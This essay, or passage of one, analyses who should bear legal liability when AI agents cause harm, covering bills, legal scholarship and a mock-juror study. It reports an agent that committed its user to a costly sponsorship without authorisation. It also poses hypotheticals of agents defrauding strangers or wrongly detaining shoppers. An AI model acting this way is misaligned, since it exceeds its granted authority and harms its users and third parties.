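These examples assume that companies respond to the gap between their assets and the harm they might cause. Some of the best evidence for this comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas, which the economist Judson Boomhower studied in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). An operator with few assets could leave behind polluted land or unplugged wells and avoid the cleanup bill through bankruptcy. Texas then began requiring operators to post bonds, which work like insurance for the state if an operator doesn't clean up. Bond issuers have their own money at stake, so they charge riskier operators more.

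Boomhower found that the requirement drove some small producers out of business, especially those with poor environmental records. Small firms that stayed produced less oil, and environmental outcomes improved. These results fit the theory that firms able to escape liability take too little care and carry on too much of the activity.

The study concerns wells, where the state knows the main hazards and can inspect a site. Insurers know much less about the risks of AI agents, so they may find it harder to set premiums that reward care. The study tested a requirement to post money in advance, not a rule that makes a second company liable. It still supports the assumption that companies, like individuals, respond when the law makes them face more of the harm they cause. The same reasoning applies if a start-up with few assets develops an AI agent for a large bank. The start-up is then the company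 with little to lose, so the bank's liability would do more good.

### What current bills would do

Legislators now face the choice between the two companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House favours lawsuits over new rules for keeping AI safe, while experts warn that US law may not cover AI agents that go rogue.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and in June 2026 the wtfvote.us tracking page for the bill listed no action after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted two model bills, which have no legal force until a state legislature enacts them. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* covers defective AI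 models. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* covers disasters such as 100 or more deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage within a year.

| Bill | Who pays | Ground for liability | Contract terms it would void |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer. The deployer pays if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach | Lack of reasonable care, a broken warranty or a dangerous defect | Terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability |
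| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm | A defective model | Promises to reimburse the developer, and waivers of victims' claims |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Developers only, though deployers remain liable under other laws | Catastrophic harm, without proof of fault or defect | Promises by others to reimburse the developer, and limits on victims' remedies |

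Under the AI LEAD Act, if the start-up is insolvent, the bank may be liable to the same extent as the start-up would have been. The bank can seek reimbursement, but a claim against an insolvent company is worth little, so the bank bears most of the loss. This gives it a reason to choose developers that are careful or well insured, much as *Becker* gave hirers a reason to check their contractors' finances. If the start-up is in court and able to pay, the judge must dismiss the claim against the bank unless the bank modified or misused the system.

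The bill would probably also encourage the $6,000 improvement. A victim who claims that a design was defective must ordinarily show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a $6,000 change that prevents $10,000 of expected harm would probably qualify. But once the developer has made the change, the AI agent may no longer be defective, even though it still causes $10,000 of expected harm. If neither company is liable for that harm, the AI agent's price won't reflect it, and deployers will use the agent too much. Liability without proof of a defect would correct this, but only the bill on catastrophic harm imposes it.

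Sykes relies on contracts to move a loss to the party that can best bear or prevent it, so banning those contracts has a drawback. A developer who is liable for accidents that a solvent deployer could prevent cheaply would normally ask the deployer to promise reimbursement for judgments that result from careless use. Both model bills would void that promise. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act reduces the problem by letting a defendant who has paid recover from the others according to how far each caused the harm. Under the bill on catastrophic harm, a developer can seek such contributions only from other developers.

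The stated reason for the ban in both bills is that developers use contracts to pass liability to companies that have little ability to test or safeguard the models. On Sykes's analysis, this is a good reason to let victims sue the developer, but not always a reason to void a deployer's promise to reimburse the developer. If the deployer has only $200,000, the developer still bears the other $800,000 of the loss. Together, the companies still bear the full loss and gain $10,000 from the improvement. The ban is more useful if the deployer is solvent but can't judge the risk it is accepting. The developer could then shift the loss to the deployer without lowering its price much, and would have little reason to make the improvement.

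The AI LEAD Act is less restrictive. It bans only terms that "unreasonably" limit liability, which leaves courts to decide whether a particular promise of reimbursement is unreasonable.

If the harm is catastrophic, the developer may be judgment-proof too, like Shavell's electric utility with its nuclear plant. The model bill makes developers strictly liable for such disasters but doesn't require them to hold insurance or post a bond, the measure that changed behaviour in Texas.

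Proposals in Congress increasingly focus on the developer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft in December 2026. The act would go further than a product defect rule if victims did not have to prove a defect. Its effect on deployers' care would depend on whether developers could still recover from deployers by contract. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes a draft by Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that a bill by Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers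 and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill in Illinois that would instead protect developers of frontier models, the most capable models, from liability for critical harms. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would apply this protection if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If an AI agent caused a harm covered by the bill and its deployer had only $200,000, the victims could collect no more than that from the two companies, and the developer would again have no liability to reduce by making the $6,000 improvement.

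## Where does the comparison with an employee fail?

An employee decides how carefully to work, and Sykes's model depends on this. Sykes assumes that only the agent is responsible for avoiding harm, although the principal may try to motivate the agent.

An AI agent's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it and on the instructions, permissions and checks its deployer chose. A company that gives an AI agent access to its bank account without a spending limit resembles a principal who supplies defective equipment, a case Sykes leaves out of his model. Many accidents involving AI agents would therefore be cases of joint care, in which more than one party could have prevented the harm. Sykes leaves these cases to a 1980 article by the legal economists William Landes and Richard Posner. He points out that they ignore insolvency and mostly ignore the cost of shifting losses by contract,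 which are the two main problems in his own analysis.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that the harm depends on how careful the developer, the deployer and sometimes the victim are, so a liability rule should give each of them a reason to be careful.

### When both companies need to take care

Suppose an AI agent has a 3% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The developer can spend $6,000 on better training, and the deployer can spend $6,000 on having an employee approve large payments. Each precaution lowers the chance by one percentage point and so prevents $10,000 of expected harm. Both companies can pay any judgment, but neither can see what the other does.

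| Who pays for an accident | Who takes precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, always | Developer only | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| The deployer, always | Deployer only | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Each company pays half | Neither | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Any company that was careless, otherwise the victim | Both | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| The deployer if it was careless, otherwise the developer | Both | $10,000 | $22,000 |

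Splitting the loss equally works worst, because each company would have to spend $6,000 on care to save itself $5,000, so neither would do it. Under a negligence rule, a careless company expects to pay at least $10,000, so both take care. But victims then bear the remaining $10,000, so deployers use the AI agent too much. Making the developer pay whenever the deployer was careful also corrects this overuse, if courts can tell whether the deployer was careful.

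### An AI agent has nothing to lose

Sykes's principals motivate their agents through pay, the threat of dismissal and the right to recover damages from them. An AI agent has no wages, career or savings. The numerical rewards that developers use in training shape its behaviour in advance, and nobody can take them back after an accident. If a deployer switches to a competitor's AI agent, the developer loses the revenue. Financial penalties therefore have to fall on the companies.

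Some of the difficulties that human agents create in Sykes's model don't arise with AI agents. The building firm would have had to put $450,000 at stake to make its contractor take precautions the firm couldn't observe, but a company can restrict an AI agent's permissions without paying it to accept the restrictions. Vicarious liability also can't make an AI agent less careful by relieving it of a loss, because the AI agent never bore one. Sykes's case against vicarious liability is strongest when the agent is solvent and the principal can't observe how careful it is. With AI agents, that situation can arise only between the companies involved.

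An employer who offers a bonus for accident-free work doesn't need to know how to prevent accidents, because the bonus gives the employee a reason to find out. With an AI agent, someone at the developer or deployer has to identify the unsafe behaviour and work out how to change it.

Activity logs make some of this easier. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that courts rely on complete, timestamped records of an AI agent's instructions, outputs, intermediate steps and use of other software. A deployer could check such a log to see whether the agent asked for approval before making a payment, much as the building firm could check for a barricade. But the log may not show whether the agent had good reason to trust the website it paid. Companies may also keep poor records if good ones could help a victim sue them, as some employers do with records of their staff. To address this, Yao would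 let courts draw conclusions against a company that controlled the logging and failed to preserve the evidence.

### One model can fail everywhere at once

Sykes expects employers to bear risk better than employees partly because a large pool of similar agents "creates instant diversification". This works if accidents are largely independent, as they usually are among delivery drivers. But copies of one AI model share the same flaws, so a single kind of unusual input or attack could make many of them fail together.

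For example, if 1,000 deployers use the same model and each has a 1% chance of a $1,000,000 accident every year, the total expected harm is $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, there will be about ten in a typical year and very rarely more than twenty. If they are perfectly correlated, all 1,000 will happen together once every 100 years on average, causing $1 billion of harm, and there will be none in the other years. Real failures would probably fall between these two cases.

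A thousand accidents at once might bankrupt a developer that could easily pay for ten a year. Owning many stocks would also protect shareholders less if the failure hit hundreds of companies together. Insurance may not cover the losses, because policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, as Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a legal mandate that would encourage a specialised insurer to cover the major developers for these risks.

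Linked failures therefore weaken Sykes's argument that the company is better able to bear the risk. They don't affect his argument about the scale of activity, because the average harm is still $10 million a year.

### Wrongs outside the task

The comparison also has legal problems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that vicarious liability would leave some victims without a remedy and give developers perverse incentives. He imagines someone who asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a party. While browsing, the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. A court might place the fraud within the scope of employment if it were closely related to the shopping. Because it isn't, holding the deployer or developer liable would stretch the doctrine considerably.

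Yao handles such cases by distinguishing a detour, in which an employee departs slightly from the job, from a frolic, in which the employee abandons it. An AI agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it is on a frolic. The deployer is then not liable for the agent's conduct, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. A court would decide whether there was a frolic by looking in the log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the deployer's goal.

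Yao contrasts this with an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao does not count this as a frolic, because the sponsorship was meant to get Heyneman into Davos. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, since Heyneman chose the goal and left the method open. The developer might be liable for failing to build in a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make payments.

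Treating an AI agent as a contractor has the same weakness as the control test, because deployers can reduce their liability by supervising less. The frolic rule relies on product liability, which, as Herbosch notes, consistently excludes purely economic losses. The stranger in the party example lost only money, so the rule would relieve the deployer of liability without giving the stranger a claim against the developer.

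An AI agent probably cannot go on a frolic in the usual sense either. An employee on a frolic has abandoned the job for private purposes, but an AI agent does not act outside its deployment. An agent that defrauds a stranger during a shopping task would not have met the stranger without that task, so under Sykes's test for scope of employment, the task fully caused the fraud.

### Models that developers no longer control

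In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer lets anyone download a model that it has not trained to avoid harmful outputs. Someone downloads the model and asks it a question, and it outputs the false statement that an innocent person is a convicted arsonist. The model is no longer acting for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a wayward young person job training and is not liable when he later commits a tort while working for someone else.

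This is a sound objection to treating the developer as an employer, but the developer could still have taken precautions before releasing the model. Ramakrishnan thinks the victim should plausibly have a claim if the developer failed to take them, and negligence law could provide one. He is less sure about cases where someone else has removed the developer's safeguards, because liability in those cases might make open release too expensive.

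### Whose carelessness counts?

To apply the employer's rule to an AI agent, a court must decide whether the agent itself was careless, and Ramakrishnan argues that this is often the wrong question. Suppose a model misidentifies a poisonous mushroom as edible. If it made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a database that its developer had supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its own developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability should depend on how the court resolves that question.

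The same question can distort a developer's choice of precautions. Ramakrishnan describes a developer whose model could help users carry out cyberattacks. The developer can fine-tune the model (train it further) to refuse requests that seem malicious, or it can verify users' identities before giving them a version that readily helps. Vicarious liability gives the developer a reason to prefer fine-tuning even if the identity checks work equally well or better.

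For example, suppose that fine-tuning costs $6,000, identity checks cost $4,000, and either leaves $10,000 of expected harm. Identity checks are the better choice because they cost less. But when a malicious user gets through, a court may find that the fine-tuned model was reasonably cautious and that the version behind the identity checks was careless. The developer would then expect to pay $6,000 in total with fine-tuning and $14,000 with identity checks, including liability for the harm, so it would choose fine-tuning.

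A developer that had to pay for every misuse would choose the identity checks, because its total cost would be $14,000 instead of $16,000. The objection therefore applies to proposals that make liability depend on whether the machine acted wrongfully, as Huberman's does, and not to strict liability in general. The problem is smaller with human employees, because much of the relevant care is up to the employee.

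### What would a careful AI agent have done?

A court that does ask whether an AI agent was careless needs something to compare it with. A statistical approach, for which Ramakrishnan cites Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) among other works, would count a model as negligent if it performs worse than an appropriate baseline. The baseline might be the error rate of competent doctors for a diagnostic model, or the crash rate of ordinary cars for a self-driving car.

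Ramakrishnan replies that this becomes circular as professionals adopt the technology. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, the model's error rate will match theirs, and the model can never be found negligent. A patient it misdiagnoses would have to prove that the doctor was careless. Sykes makes a similar objection to the trade-practice standard in *Becker*.

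Courts could avoid the circle by using doctors who work without AI as the baseline, but that would excuse a model that outperforms those doctors even if it is much worse than other available models. Herbosch argues that a doctor may be negligent for using an outdated AI agent even if it generally outperforms human doctors. A better baseline might be the best alternative reasonably available at the time, which courts could identify most easily for narrow tasks with good records.

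General-purpose models are harder to judge. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and, through a malfunction, burns it down. No human job provides an obvious comparison. If courts compare the assistant with other AI agents instead, he sees no principled way to decide whether those agents should share its architecture, computing power, tasks or surrounding software.

### Fraud and false imprisonment

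Ramakrishnan sees much less difficulty with intentional wrongs. He thinks an AI agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the legal sense, whether or not it is conscious. He concedes that vicarious liability has a significant advantage here, because negligence law gives some victims no remedy.

Negligence law generally imposes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss to strangers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court denied the lender recovery in negligence. If a developer carelessly releases an AI agent that defrauds someone, the same rule would prevent the victim from recovering from the developer in negligence, even if the fraud was foreseeable.

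False imprisonment creates a similar gap. Ramakrishnan imagines a shop that uses an AI agent to detain suspected shoplifters by locking the doors or directing robots to hold them. The developer fails to test the agent properly, and it detains an innocent customer. Most common-law authority protects people from intentional imprisonment but not from negligent imprisonment, so the customer has no negligence claim against the developer. Vicarious liability would close this gap by attributing the AI agent's intentional wrong to the developer.

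On Sykes's analysis this advantage matters a great deal, because a developer that owes nothing saves nothing by testing more carefully.

Ramakrishnan would still rather change negligence law, though courts would first have to adopt the change. They could require developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. They could also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. He prefers this approach partly because it could also hold liable other companies that contributed to the harm, such as a testing firm that missed the danger or a supplier of bad training data. Vicarious liability would not cover these companies, because courts could not plausibly treat them as the AI agent's employer.

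### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan and Herbosch both want to adapt existing law, but they disagree about developers. Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence. Foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI agents, can greatly benefit people who never pay for them. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm without receiving all of the benefits, so it may withhold useful capabilities.

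Herbosch recognises the same problem but would generally make developers strictly liable. He makes exceptions where the deployer was well informed about the AI agent's limits and chose to rely on it, or where much of the benefit goes to others. Deployers would be liable only for negligence, under a standard that becomes stricter the more they know. For example, a doctor who was thoroughly warned about a simple classification tool would be responsible for relying on a harmful result.

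Herbosch would move the law towards this by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American law already imposes strict liability. If an AI agent's wider benefits justify relieving companies of some of the cost, he suggests that compulsory insurance or public subsidies should cover that part, so that victims don't have to.

In the example with two $6,000 precautions, Herbosch's general rule leads both companies to take care and makes the developer pay for the $10,000 of harm that remains. A negligence rule leads to the same precautions but leaves victims to bear the $10,000. Herbosch's rule therefore fits Sykes's concern with the scale of activity better. The case for Ramakrishnan's rule is stronger if the benefits to outsiders are large and governments are unlikely to subsidise them.

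### How mock jurors assign fault to an AI system

Whatever rule the law adopts, American juries will often have to divide fault between the parties. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues published a preregistered experiment on how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four short scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

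Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user who prompted the AI system, the company that provided it, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both scenarios, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system at least once, in a total of 97 responses. In 71 of these responses (73%), some of the AI system's share went to the victim, the user or both in the second round, rather than all of it going to the company.

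Three participants who started with the same division of fault show the range of responses:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Victim's compensation for a $100,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Second round, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second round, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Second round, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

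The compensation figures are based on the assumption that the court reduces damages by the victim's share of fault and that the victim can collect the rest. In states that bar recovery by any victim who is even partly at fault, all three victims would receive nothing.

The second participant scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. By that standard, fault moved to the victim or user in only 26 of 95 responses, or 27%. This is the more cautious figure, because the higher one assumes that the company should answer for everything the AI system did. In two of the scenarios, the company did not contribute to the harm, and some participants may have moved fault away from it for that reason. The participants also worked from a paragraph of text, without the evidence and deliberation that real jurors would have.

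In a final round, the researchers explained how percentages of fault affect compensation, to see whether participants would adjust their findings to help the victim. Few responses crossed a threshold that changed who could recover or who had to pay (10 of 258 under rules with such thresholds, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group).

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect full damages from any company or user that carelessly deployed or used the AI system. This would help when fault moves to a user who can't pay, but not in the 23 responses where it moved only to the victim. Vicarious liability would help there too, because an employer has to pay its employee's entire share. But jurors would first have to decide how much the AI system was at fault, and to judge whether it was careless they would need the baseline that Ramakrishnan thinks is often missing.
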